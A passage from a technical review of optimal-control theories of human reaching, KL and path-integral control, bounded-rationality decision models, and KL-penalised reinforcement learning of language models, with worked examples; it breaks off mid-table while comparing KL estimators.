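They found the combinations by inverse optimal control, which works backwards from behaviour to a cost. The total cost is a weighted sum of the eight candidates. For each trial set of weights, an inner program solves the optimal control problem to predict a path from each starting posture. An outer search compares these paths with the person's average measured paths, scores the errors in position and curvature, and adjusts the weights to reduce them. The same weights had to fit all five postures. Only the ratios of the weights matter, so the researchers fixed one weight at 1. Because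 the search can stop at a local minimum, they restarted it from random weights and found that the answers were fairly stable. Fitting all 20 people required solving the inner problem about 10,000 times.

The candidates have different units, so a large weight doesn't imply a large contribution to the total cost. Berret and colleagues therefore reported each candidate's share of that total. On average, energy accounted for about 40 per cent and joint smoothness (joint acceleration and joint jerk together) for about 35 per cent. Fifteen of the 20 people clearly fitted this description. Effort and torque change contributed almost nothing.

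The average error of the fitted paths ranged from 1.7 to 6.5 cm across people. Two people behaved unusually. One touched points all over the bar, and the other became much more variable halfway through. Their fitted costs contained no energy term, and their errors were large, at 6.1 and 6.2 cm. Berret and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can detect people who are minimising something else, which is plausible, since wandering over the bar wastes energy. However, the largest error, 6.5 cm, came from a person they did not class as unusual, so a large error does not reliably indicate a different strategy.

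### Where the mix fits and where it fails

Berret and colleagues next used the same mix of costs for everyone, weighting energy ten times as heavily as joint acceleration, and compared its predictions with those of each cost alone. Joint smoothness alone predicted the point of contact best, with an average error of about 5 cm, compared with about 8 cm for the mix, 11 cm for energy alone and 23 cm for effort alone.

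The cost functionals ranked differently on the shape of the path. From four of the five postures, the finger usually arched above the straight line to its endpoint. Minimising joint acceleration makes both joint angles follow the same time course, and from two of these four postures the resulting path ran well below the line. Minimising energy gave an arch that was too high. The mix gave paths between these two, close to the measured ones. It also reproduced the loose coupling between shoulder and elbow from some postures, whereas minimising joint acceleration alone always couples them perfectly.

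The mix had an advantage in this comparison because its weights came from fits to the same reaches. Using one ratio for all 20 people limits that advantage but doesn't remove it.

People also always slowed down for longer than the mix predicted, and spent only 42 per cent of the movement speeding up. Minimum jerk has the same fault because it puts peak speed exactly halfway through the movement, although its ratio of peak to mean speed, 1.875, is close to the observed 1.8 to 2.1. Slowing down for longer would make sense if people were trying to land accurately, but none of the eight costs includes accuracy.

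Wochner and colleagues repeated the analysis in simulation from one starting posture, replacing the joint torques with six model muscles. Among the existing costs, a mix of energy and joint jerk again gave the most realistic path. But the hand's speed rose too early and its peak was too low, even when the simulation limited the movement to one second. Adding an effort term, which discourages strong muscle stimulation, produced a realistic bell-shaped speed profile with a peak of 0.85 metres per second. In the earlier study, effort had been among the worst costs on its own and had almost no share in the fitted mixes. The combination of costs that best predicts movement therefore depends on how the researcher models the body. The muscle model is crude in one respect, since it holds the stimulation of each muscle constant throughout a reach.

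### Do the weights carry over?

If people minimise a cost, it should predict reaches that were not used to fit it. If the weights in a combined cost must change for every new task, they only describe each task after the fact. Berret and colleagues acknowledge that a theory in which the brain can combine costs as each task requires could fit almost any result.

Vu, Isableu and Berret (2016), in *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement*, asked people to point to any spot on a horizontal surface at slow, normal and fast speeds, with and without a weight on the forearm. People landed nearer to the body when they moved faster or carried the weight. As speed and load increased, terms that depend only on motion made up a smaller share of the fitted costs, and terms involving forces or energy made up a larger share. Oguz, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *An Inverse Optimal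 Control Approach to Explain Human Arm Reaching Control*, recorded 15 people making 81 kinds of reach, from nine starting postures to nine target areas. The best-fitting mix of costs also changed with the starting and final postures.

These changes don't rule out a fixed cost, because the shares can change while the weights stay the same. If the cost is aE + bS, with energy E and smoothness S, doubling E for a faster movement raises energy's share without changing a or b. But Oguz and colleagues interpret their result as a real change in how the brain combines controllers, and they propose a higher level of control that sets the combination. To predict a new reach, that proposal needs a rule for choosing the weights, fixed in advance.

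Prediction from one person to another has been more successful. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the bar reaches of two people. Its method gives every trajectory a probability that falls exponentially with its cost, then finds the weights that make the recorded reaches most probable. The weights can change from one phase of a reach to the next. Constant weights fitted to one person's movements had an average joint-angle error of 10.4 degrees on those movements and 11.5 degrees on the second person's. The errors were 6.4 and 7.9 degrees with six phases per reach, and 5.6 and 8.2 degrees with eight. Going from six phases to eight therefore improved the fit to the first person but slightly worsened the prediction of the second, as one would expect if the extra weights had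 begun to fit the first person's quirks.

The follow-up, *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026), used recordings of 15 people to look for one time-varying cost that would fit all of them in all five postures. The baseline was Berret's approach, with constant weights for each person. The paper's headline figure is a 27 per cent reduction in error, but the errors listed for the five postures average 12.5 degrees, against 15.7 for the baseline, a reduction of 20 per cent. The gain also varied by posture. The average error fell from 16.2 to 7.8 degrees for movements from one posture, but the shoulder predictions from three others were worse than the baseline, by 3 degrees in one case and by a fraction of a degree in the other two.

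The new cost has far more freedom than the old one. It has seven weights for every two time steps, or three and a half per step, whereas only two joint torques drive the arm at each step. A cost this flexible could match almost any single reach. Fitting 75 reaches by 15 people with the same weights is much harder, and the result does suggest that people share a pattern in time. But the reaches used for fitting and evaluation came from the same people and the same task, so the study doesn't show that the cost would predict movements by new people or in a new task.

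The two analyses of these recordings also differ on what people minimise. Energy had the largest share in Berret's fits. In the 2026 fits, joint acceleration dominates, especially at the start and end of a reach, while torque change contributes in the middle and energy matters little. Mehrdad and colleagues suggest that the errors in the older fits were so large that many mixes of costs would have fit about equally well, so the role of energy may never have been identifiable. The same could be true of their own fits, which have errors of 8 to 18 degrees. The two groups also scored their fits differently. Berret's group compared finger paths, and Mehrdad's compared joint angles and velocities.

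Few costs have been tested on more than one task. Berret and colleagues confirmed that their mix accurately predicts reaches to a point, but almost every cost does that. They also tested two people reaching to a horizontal bar, and the mix, energy alone and the geodesic cost all predicted those movements better than torque, torque change and effort did. This agrees with the original ranking but doesn't favour the mix over the two simpler costs. Mehrdad and colleagues list reaching in three dimensions as the next step for their cost. So far, there is stronger evidence that a cost can transfer between people within one task than that a single cost predicts reaching in general.

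### What a good fit shows about the brain

A good fit doesn't show that the brain computes the functional or searches for its minimum. Years of practice could have left people with a fixed rule that produces reaches with a low value of the functional, like the robot wired to turn left. Berret and colleagues speculate that the spinal cord and the parts of the brain that regulate the body's internal state control the weighting of energy and smoothness, but recordings of arm movements can't test this. Under active inference, covered later, motor commands are predictions about sensation and don't come from minimising a movement cost.

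A good fit also doesn't establish which cost is right, as the disagreement over energy illustrates. A later section covers the theorems on when behaviour determines a cost at all. In practice, researchers can narrow the choice by asking a more limited question. *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* (2024) compares two objectives, keeping position errors small and keeping velocity errors small. The researchers use an optimal control model to simulate the behaviour each objective would produce, then look for those signatures in the data. Experimenters can check the method against a known answer in people, by instructing them to pursue one objective or asking them afterwards which they pursued, but with monkeys they have only the behaviour.

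A cost can also be used to predict neural activity. *When and why does motor preparation arise in recurrent neural network models* simulates a network that stands in for the motor cortex and drives a model arm. The paper calculates which inputs to the network would minimise a standard control cost in a task where the arm has to wait before reaching. The best inputs began well before the movement did, so the cost predicts preparatory activity that the arm's movement doesn't reveal. This prediction depends on how the network is connected as well as on the cost. An algorithm found the inputs, so observing such activity in an animal would show that its brain prepares in the way that minimising the cost requires, but not how it came to do so.

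## KL control: paying for departures from default behaviour

An agent that minimises only its expected cost never needs to randomise. But people's reaching movements and choices vary, and a functional needs another term to predict this variation. KL control adds a penalty on the KL divergence between the agent's behaviour and a default, such as what a machine does with its motors off or what a person does out of habit.

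Let p be the default distribution over trajectories, q the distribution that the agent produces, and C the total cost of a trajectory. The functional is

F[q] = E_q[C] + λ·KL(q‖p)

where E_q[C] is the average cost under q. The temperature λ, a positive number, is the price of one unit of divergence. Language-model developers use the same functional with an existing model as the default, as the next section explains.

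### The minimum in closed form

The minimiser of F is the Gibbs distribution:

p*(x) = p(x)·exp(−C(x)/λ) / Z, with Z = E_p[exp(−C/λ)]

It takes the default probability of each trajectory x, shrinks it by a factor that depends on the cost, and divides by Z so that the probabilities sum to one. To prove that it minimises F, take logarithms and solve for the cost:

C(x) = λ log(p(x)/p*(x)) − λ log Z

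Substituting this into F, the default p cancels inside the logarithms and leaves

F[q] = λ·KL(q‖p*) − λ log Z

Only the KL term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p* and positive otherwise. So the Gibbs distribution is the unique minimiser, and the minimum is

−λ log E_p[exp(−C/λ)]

Physicists know this quantity as a free energy.

Suppose λ = 1 and an agent chooses between two outcomes with default probabilities of 0.5 each and costs of 0 and 2. The weights are 0.5 and 0.5e⁻² ≈ 0.068, which sum to Z ≈ 0.568. Dividing each weight by Z gives the best probabilities, 0.881 and 0.119.

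| Behaviour | Probability of the cheaper outcome | Expected cost | KL from default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibbs distribution | 0.881 | 0.238 | 0.328 | 0.566 |
| Always the cheaper outcome | 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The total of 0.566 equals −log 0.568, which matches the formula. Always taking the lower-cost outcome removes the expected cost but more than doubles the divergence. This is never optimal here, however low λ is, because the slope of the KL term becomes infinite as the probability of the higher-cost outcome approaches zero. The optimal probability of the lower-cost outcome is 0.9997 with λ = 0.25 and 0.55 with λ = 10.

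### Linearly solvable decision processes

The formula averages over whole trajectories, and their number grows exponentially with their length. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, found a way to work one step at a time. His agent doesn't choose among actions. It sets the probabilities q(s′|s) of the next state directly, and pays a cost c(s) for being in state s plus λ times the KL divergence from the default probabilities p(s′|s). The value function then satisfies

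V(s) = c(s) + min over q of [E_q[V(s′)] + λ·KL(q‖p)]

The bracket is the functional F with V(s′) as the cost, so we already know its minimum:

V(s) = c(s) − λ log Σ p(s′|s)·exp(−V(s′)/λ)

Writing z(s) = exp(−V(s)/λ) turns this into

z(s) = exp(−c(s)/λ) Σ p(s′|s)·z(s′)

which is linear in z. The optimal transition probabilities are proportional to p(s′|s)·z(s′), the default reweighted by the exponentiated value of each next state. *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* includes a proof that minimising step by step gives the same optimum as minimising over distributions of whole trajectories.

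Suppose a robot is leaving a corridor that has a far position, a near position and an exit. Each step before the exit costs 1, and λ = 1. By default the robot moves from far to near, and from near it either exits or goes back to far, with equal probability. The exit has no further cost, so its z is 1, and the equations are

z(far) = e⁻¹·z(near)

z(near) = e⁻¹·[½·z(far) + ½]

Solving the two linear equations gives z(near) = 0.197 and z(far) = 0.073, which correspond to values of 1.62 and 2.62. This avoids the repeated rounds of policy iteration. From the near position, the robot should exit with probability 1/(1 + 0.073) = 0.93. Always exiting would have a total cost of 1.69, because the divergence from a fair coin is 0.69.

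The value also depends on how many default moves lead somewhere good. If both default moves from a state lead to states of value V, the agent can follow the default and incur no divergence. If only one does and the other is disastrous, the agent has to force the good move, which incurs a divergence of 0.69 in this example. An agent that minimises expected cost alone would be indifferent between these two situations. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) describes this as a built-in preference for error tolerance.

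The same paper applies the equations to ordinary problems by approximating them with a linearly solvable process. On a map of the internet with 190,914 routers, the method recovered every shortest path length to a chosen destination after rounding, about five times faster than dynamic programming. Todorov hadn't compared the method thoroughly with specialised shortest-path algorithms. In a machine-repair problem, the approximate policy cost 0.9 per cent more than the optimal one, and a random policy cost 64 per cent more. These results are encouraging, but the paper gives no general bound on the approximation error.

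Linearity also lets an agent learn z by watching the default behaviour. After each observed step from s to s′, it moves its estimate of z(s) partway towards exp(−c(s)/λ)·z(s′). This rule, Z-learning, estimates the optimal value although the agent never acts optimally while learning. In Todorov's grid-world tests it learned faster than Q-learning, a standard method that estimates a separate value for every action in every state.

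Solutions can also be added. If z₁ and z₂ solve two problems that differ only in their final costs, z₁ + z₂ solves the problem whose exponentiated final cost is the sum of theirs. But a discount factor below 1 makes the equation nonlinear, so these methods suit problems with a deadline or a goal state better than the discounted problems common in reinforcement learning.

### Path-integral control

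Bert Kappen found a similar result for continuous motion, which he first published in 2005. Kappen (2008), in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, starts from a system whose own dynamics can be arbitrarily complicated but whose control enters simply. In one dimension,

dx = (b(x) + u) dt + noise

where b is the drift without control and the noise adds variance σ² per unit time. The running cost is g(x) + ½ru², and the terminal cost is h. The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, with its extra term for noise, is

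−∂V/∂t = min over u of [g + ½ru² + (b + u)·∂V/∂x + ½σ²·∂²V/∂x²]

The minimum is at u = −(1/r)·∂V/∂x. Substituting it back leaves a term −(1/2r)(∂V/∂x)², which makes the equation nonlinear. Now put V = −λ log z. This term becomes

−(λ²/2r)·(∂z/∂x)²/z²

and the noise term contributes

+(λσ²/2)·(∂z/∂x)²/z²

along with a term in the second derivative of z. The two squared terms cancel if λ = rσ². What remains is linear:

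∂z/∂t = (g/λ)·z − b·∂z/∂x − ½σ²·∂²z/∂x²

with z = exp(−h/λ) at the deadline. Erwin Schrödinger used the same transformation in the early days of quantum mechanics, and Wendell Fleming brought it into control theory in 1978.

The solution is an average over paths with the control switched off:

z(t, x) = E_p[exp(−C/λ)]

where C is the state cost along the rest of the path plus the terminal cost. The value −λ log z is therefore the Gibbs minimum again. The reason is that the quadratic control cost is a KL penalty in disguise. Over a short time δ, the controlled and uncontrolled positions are both Gaussian with variance σ²δ, and their means differ by uδ. The KL divergence between them is u²δ/(2σ²), and multiplying by λ = rσ² gives ½ru²δ, the control cost. A study of the brain, *Optimal Control Costs of Brain State Transitions in Linear Stochastic Systems*, uses the equivalence between KL and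 quadratic cost to estimate how much control it takes to move neural activity from one state to another.

An agent can therefore find its control by simulation. It runs many uncontrolled paths from its current state, weights each by exp(−C/λ), where C is the path's cost, and takes the weighted average of their initial random displacements. Suppose three paths cost 1, 2 and 3, with λ = 1, and noise displaced them by +0.1, 0 and −0.1 in the first tenth of a second. Their normalised weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the average displacement is 0.058. Dividing this by 0.1 seconds gives the control, a velocity of 0.58. A real estimate needs far more paths but no grid of states, and it works even if the costs have sharp edges.

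This made the method attractive in robotics. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) traces its development from Kappen's work to an algorithm for improving robot policies, and to model-predictive path integral control, which draws new samples as its planning horizon moves forward.

### When to commit to one of two targets

Noise can change an optimal agent's choice of action as well as its accuracy. Kappen illustrates this with a drunken spider that can get home by crossing a narrow bridge over a lake or by walking the longer way round. With little noise, the spider should head for the bridge if it starts close enough. With more noise, it would almost certainly fall in, so it should walk round.

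In another of his examples, noise determines when to choose. A point moves along a line and has to be at either 1 or −1 when time T has elapsed. It can control its velocity, and noise adds variance σ² per unit time. An uncontrolled point at x reaches each target with a Gaussian probability density, so z is proportional to

exp(−(x − 1)²/(2σ²T)) + exp(−(x + 1)²/(2σ²T))

The optimal control is σ²·(∂z/∂x)/z, which works out as

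u = (m − x)/T, with m = tanh(x/(σ²T))

The point should steer towards m, a weighted average of the two targets. Each target's weight is the probability that an uncontrolled path reaches it, given that the path reaches one of the two.

Take σ² = 1 and x = 0.1, slightly closer to the target at 1. With 2 seconds left, m is 0.05, so the point should move back towards the middle at a speed of 0.025. With half a second left, m is 0.197, so the point should move away from the middle at a speed of 0.19. Without noise, m would be 1 from the start, and the point would head straight for the nearer target.

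Near the middle, m is approximately x/(σ²T), so the best control changes direction at σ²T = 1, when the variance that noise will still add equals the squared distance from the middle to a target. Before then, noise may well carry the point to either target unaided, so effort spent on choosing one early could be wasted. Halving the noise variance doubles the time before the deadline at which the agent should commit. Kappen calls the change symmetry breaking because the value function goes from having one minimum, midway between the targets, to having two. This problem has a single switch, but Kappen notes that in others the best control may alternate between waiting and committing as the deadline approaches.

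### What the linear equations require

In several dimensions, the condition λ = rσ² becomes the requirement that the noise covariance equal λBR⁻¹Bᵀ, where B gives the directions in which the controls act and R gives the penalties for using them. Noise can therefore act only in directions in which the agent can also push, which Todorov considers the most significant restriction. A motor that drives a mass satisfies this requirement if random forces disturb the mass, but not if its position also shifts at random.

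The penalty on control in each direction must also be inversely proportional to the variance of the noise in that direction. If gusts of wind push a drone sideways with four times the variance that they have forwards, the penalty on sideways thrust has to be a quarter of the penalty on forward thrust, regardless of how much fuel each uses. An engineer can accept this restriction to make the computation easy, but it is harder to justify in a model fitted to an animal, because the directions in which the animal's movements are noisy may not be the ones in which it finds effort easy.

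In the discrete version, the agent sets every transition probability, including those that the environment determines, such as whether the delivery robot finds the door open. This makes risky options look better than they are. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) discusses this error as optimistic inference, which a later section covers.

The default must also give nonzero probability to every transition the agent needs, because a transition with default probability zero keeps probability zero under every policy with a finite KL penalty. This is useful when it prevents a simulated robot from jumping through walls, but harmful when the default leaves out a good move that the agent could make. Reducing the weight on the penalty does not make that move available.

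Sampling becomes harder as λ falls, because the average of exp(−C/λ) comes to depend on a few paths with very low costs. If the costs of uncontrolled paths have a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, estimating z to within about 10 per cent takes 172 paths at λ = 1, about 5,400 at λ = 0.5 and almost 900 million at λ = 0.25. Kappen saw this problem when he simulated a particle that had to pass through one of two gaps in a wall. Most uncontrolled paths hit the wall, and he used 100,000 paths for each starting point. Steering the samples along the best noise-free paths, and correcting the weights for the steering, gave much better estimates with only 100. Steering requires a rough solution first, which may be hard to find in a complicated problem.

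Even an exact solution can fail numerically at low temperatures. Double-precision arithmetic rounds exp(−746) to zero, so a state cost of 746 at λ = 1, or 75 at λ = 0.1, makes z zero.

### Divergence as the cost of a decision

Kappen interprets the KL term as physical effort, whereas Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, interpret it as the effort of working out what to do. An antelope that compared every escape route before running would be eaten before it finished. Ortega and Braun therefore describe a decision as a change from a default distribution p, which requires no thought, to a final distribution q, and penalise the change by λ·KL(q‖p). This is a theory of bounded rationality, the study of how agents decide when time and computation are limited.

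The logarithm in the KL divergence follows from assumptions about the cost of narrowing down a set of options. The cost f(a) depends only on the default probability a of the set that remains, and rises as a falls. Narrowing to a set of probability a, and then to a fraction b of that probability, must cost the same as doing both in one step, so f(ab) = f(a) + f(b). Only positive multiples of −log a satisfy these conditions. Singling out one of eight equally likely options therefore costs three times as much as singling out one of two.

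Ortega and Braun compare this with compressing a gas. Squeezing a single molecule into a fraction a of its box at constant temperature takes work proportional to −log a. But moving a door or a train into one of two positions takes far more work than moving a molecule, even though each settles one binary choice. So the physics supports using a logarithm but doesn't determine the value of λ for a decision.

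The theory also faces a regress. Finding the best trade-off between cost and thought is harder than finding the lowest cost, so an agent short of time could hardly do it. Ortega and Braun reply that the agent draws options at random from its default, keeps the best so far and stops when its resources run out, without ever solving the trade-off. An outside observer can describe the resulting choices with the Gibbs distribution. Their claim is therefore that the functional predicts the agent's choices and that random search produces them.

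In the example with costs of 0 and 2, the best of three random draws is the lower-cost option with probability 0.875, close to the Gibbs probability of 0.881 at λ = 1. Ortega and Braun prove that the gap between the two distributions shrinks exponentially as the number of draws grows and the temperature falls correspondingly. But both distributions end up putting nearly all their probability on the best option, so this result is only weak evidence that they are similar in general. For small numbers of draws they can differ a lot. If the costs were 0 and 20, the best of three draws would still be the lower-cost option with probability 0.875, because only the ranking matters, but the Gibbs probability would be almost 1.

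The framework can also assign chance events a separate temperature. If chance events keep their default probabilities and the temperature for actions falls to zero, the result is the Bellman equation of ordinary optimal control. A negative temperature for chance events makes the agent plan as if bad outcomes were more likely than they are, and in the limit it plans for the worst case, as in robust control. KL control uses the same positive temperature for actions and chance events, so the agent plans as if it could partly control chance events.

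### Testing the theory on human choices

If λ measures a shortage of resources, giving people less time should raise it and move their choices towards the default. *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (2016) tested this by varying the time people had to solve each of a series of combinatorial puzzles. The paper reports that the model captured very well the gradual shifts in choice as time ran short. Varying the time is a good test because it changes the supposed resource without changing the puzzle. But the model also contains each person's subjective preferences, which the experimenters have to infer from choices. Many other theories also predict that people choose less accurately under time pressure.

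The main objection is that researchers fit λ, the weight on departures from the default, after seeing the behaviour. In a choice between two options with known costs and equal defaults, any preference for the lower-cost option corresponds to some positive λ. If a person chooses that option 70 per cent of the time when the costs are 0 and 2, λ is 2/ln(0.7/0.3) = 2.4, and the model fits perfectly without having predicted anything. When the costs are also unknown, doubling both them and λ leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the choices alone can't identify λ.

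More options make the model testable. With costs of 0, 1 and 2 and equal default probabilities, a single λ must account for all the choices, so the odds of the first option over the second must equal the odds of the second over the third. When the time available changes, λ should change while the costs and the default stay fixed.

The Gibbs distribution also implies that adding a third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged, provided that λ and their relative default probabilities stay the same. Critics of similar choice models have attacked this property in particular. Ortega and Braun respond that a new option may change the default, λ or both, and they suggest that changes in λ between contexts may help explain the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices that violates expected utility theory. These changes could be real, but allowing each one makes it easier to fit the theory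 to whatever people do. If the default can be chosen freely, the theory can fit any distribution q that gives every option some chance, because a default proportional to q·exp(C/λ) makes q optimal.

A test therefore needs a default measured separately, for instance from choices people make with almost no time to think, and a rule for λ fixed in advance. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* proposes a related model of the brain, in which the agent maximises reward minus λ times the divergence from a default policy. A test of this model has the same requirements, since the default policy largely determines which actions are penalised. Even a successful test would not show where the cost comes from. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) notes that an information cost may suit an economist, who wants to predict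 choices without specifying the psychology, better than a psychologist, who wants to know the source of the cost.

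## Language models trained with a KL penalty

A language model answers a question by generating tokens (words or pieces of words), drawing each one at random with probabilities that depend on the text so far. After teaching a model to predict text, developers often fine-tune it by reinforcement learning. A scoring program gives each finished answer a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The scorer may be another model that predicts which answers people prefer. In mathematics and programming it is often a checker that gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to an incorrect one.

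Training on reward alone can garble the model's language, exploit flaws in the scorer or erase earlier skills. Many developers therefore penalise divergence from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. If π is the trained model's distribution over answers to a question and π_ref is the reference model's, they maximise

E_π[R] − λ·KL(π‖π_ref)

This is the functional of KL control with its sign reversed, so the best distribution is again a Gibbs distribution:

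π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/λ) / Z

Todorov's assumption that the agent sets every transition probability is realistic for language models, at least when they don't use tools or converse with anyone. The next state is then just the text so far plus the token the model generates.

### What the optimal model would answer

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, study this target by comparing two answers at a time, which makes Z cancel:

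π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/λ)

Suppose a question has two correct answers, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001. All other answers are incorrect.

| Distribution | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.100 | 0.0010 | 0.899 |
| Optimum at λ = 1 | 0.232 | 0.0023 | 0.766 |
| Optimum at λ = 0.2 | 0.934 | 0.0093 | 0.057 |
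| Optimum at λ = 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 0.0004 |

Lowering λ moves probability from incorrect answers to correct ones, but the common correct answer stays 100 times as likely as the rare one at every λ, because the two have equal rewards.

Unequal rewards can change the ratio by many orders of magnitude. At λ = 0.01, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies it by e¹⁰, about 22,000. At λ = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the same gap multiplies it by about 10⁴³. If one of two good answers scores slightly higher, the target therefore consists almost entirely of that answer.

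When the answer with the higher reward is less likely under the reference, λ determines which answer the target favours. In one simulation, two groups of answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1 and reference log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95, respectively. The formula predicts that the target switches from favouring the first group to favouring the second as λ falls below 0.25/1.90 = 0.13. The trained policy made this switch somewhere between λ = 0.15 and λ = 0.10.

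### Reversing the divergence

Researchers call KL(π‖π_ref) the reverse KL and KL(π_ref‖π) the forward KL. A common rule of thumb is that minimising the reverse KL to a target with several peaks picks out one peak, whereas minimising the forward KL covers them all. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this rule applies to restricted families of distributions, such as a single Gaussian fitted to two peaks. A flexible model can come close to the target by minimising either divergence, so the peaks it covers depend on the shape of the target.

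With a forward KL penalty, the optimum is

π(y) = λ·π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. Answers with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio. For two answers that are equally likely under the reference and have rewards of 1 and 0.9, the ratio at λ = 0.01 is about 20 to 1, compared with 22,000 to 1 under the reverse KL. The forward penalty is much gentler here, but one answer still gets 95 per cent of the probability.

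These results are compatible with a proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025). Juneja and colleagues train one model to insert subtle errors into solutions and another to detect them, with a KL penalty on both. They prove that the optimum under such a penalty gives every action a non-zero probability if the reference does, and argue from this that the penalty helps to prevent collapse. The proof is correct, because an exponential is never zero. But if two answers are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 1, the worse one has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ at λ = 0.01, so in practice the model will never produce it. GX-Chen and colleagues use a stricter standard, calling a target diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability.

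### Raising the reward of rare answers

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all good answers become equally likely in the target. In each batch of sampled answers, it takes those whose reward reaches a threshold and picks the one most likely under the reference as an anchor, z. The reward of every other good answer y becomes

R(z) + λ·[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

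In the example above with λ = 0.1, the rare correct answer gets a bonus of 0.1 × ln 100 = 0.46. This cancels the effect of its lower probability under the reference, so each correct answer has a probability of almost one half.

GX-Chen and colleagues first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for each. Across a range of λ and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the numbers. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often and still learned the required format.

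They also trained Qwen3-1.7B to answer open-ended requests, with a reward model scoring its answers. The table compares MARA with GRPO and RLOO, two standard algorithms that compare each answer's score with those of other answers to the same request. A different reward model scored the answers in the test.

| Training | Training reward | Test reward | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
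|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The forward version produced more kinds of answer than RLOO, by about two standard errors, but the reverse version's gain was too small to distinguish from noise. Neither version restored the semantic diversity the model had before training.

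In drug discovery, the researchers added MARA to REINVENT, an established algorithm for training models that generate molecules. The change takes two lines of code, and the gains were modest. Across two tasks and two reward thresholds, REINVENT with MARA found 4 to 12 per cent more unique high-reward molecules, for example 6,834 instead of 6,569. It also needed 1 to 11 per cent fewer reward evaluations to find good molecules, which matters when each evaluation is a computationally demanding simulation. The molecules were about as varied in structure as before.

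### Collapse that the target does not predict

The experiment with 1 and 2 doesn't fit the paper's title very well. Both numbers earn the same reward, so the Gibbs target keeps the ratio they had in the original model. A run that produces only 1s matches this target only if the original model almost never produced a 2. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1. The original model favoured 1, so any run that settled on 2 certainly missed the target.

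Training can miss the optimum partly because the functional barely penalises the loss of diversity. If two correct answers are equally likely under the reference, dropping one of them adds λ ln 2 to the penalty. At λ = 0.001 that is about 0.0007, equivalent to a 0.07 percentage point drop in accuracy. A model can therefore come very close to the best possible score while producing only one of the two answers.

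Training can also push the model in that direction. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse training on reward alone in an idealised model with one adjustable number per answer. The log-ratio of the probabilities of answers i and j changes at the rate

p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

where a is an answer's reward minus the current average reward. Two correct answers have the same a, but the more common one has a larger p, so it pulls ahead. In the example with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001, the ratio rises from 100 to 1 to about 890 to 1 by the time the model is 90 per cent accurate, and to about 2,900 to 1 at 99 per cent.

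Without a KL term, nothing in the functional opposes this drift, because every mixture of the two correct answers has the same expected reward. Sinha and colleagues say their equation holds with or without KL regularisation, but it contains only the reward. A KL term adds a pull back towards the ratio of 100 to 1. Once the common answer dominates, this pull is proportional to λ and to the rare answer's probability, so it may be too weak to reverse the drift before training stops.

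Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, describe a related pattern in which training often raises Pass@1, the share of problems solved in one attempt, but lowers Pass@k, the share solved at least once in k attempts. They blame the reverse KL for narrowing the policy, but also criticise training without a KL term because it does nothing to preserve earlier knowledge. With rewards of 0 and 1, the exact optimum raises the probability of a correct answer to every training problem that the reference can solve, and so raises Pass@k for every k. The fall in Pass@k must therefore come from imperfect training or, on new problems, from how the model generalises.

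### Estimating the penalty

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over every possible answer, so developers estimate it from the answers that the model samples. Let r = π_ref(y)/π(y). Two common estimates are

K1 = −log r and K3 = r − 1 − log r

The delivery robot turns left nine times in ten, and its default is to turn left or right with equal probability. K1 is 0.59 on a left turn and −1.61 on a right turn, while K3 is 0.14 on a left turn and 2.39 on a right turn. Over many turns, both average 0.37, the true divergence. K3 is never negative, and it usually varies less from sample to sample.

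An estimate with the right average can still give the wrong gradient. Changing the model's parameters changes both the estimate for each answer and how often the model samples that answer. If a developer adds the estimate to the training loss, automatic differentiation accounts only for the change in the estimate. For K1, the resulting gradient averages zero because the probabilities always sum to one, so the penalty adds only noise. For K3, the average is the gradient of the forward KL. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, confirmed in small simulations that training with K3 in the loss converges to the forward-KL optimum instead of the Gibbs distribution. Published descriptions of GRPO put K3 in the loss.

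Subtracting the estimate from the reward as a fixed number accounts only for the change in sampling, which gives the right gradient for K1 but not for K3. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared all four combinations by training two models on mathematics problems.

| Estimate and place | Average gradient | Training |
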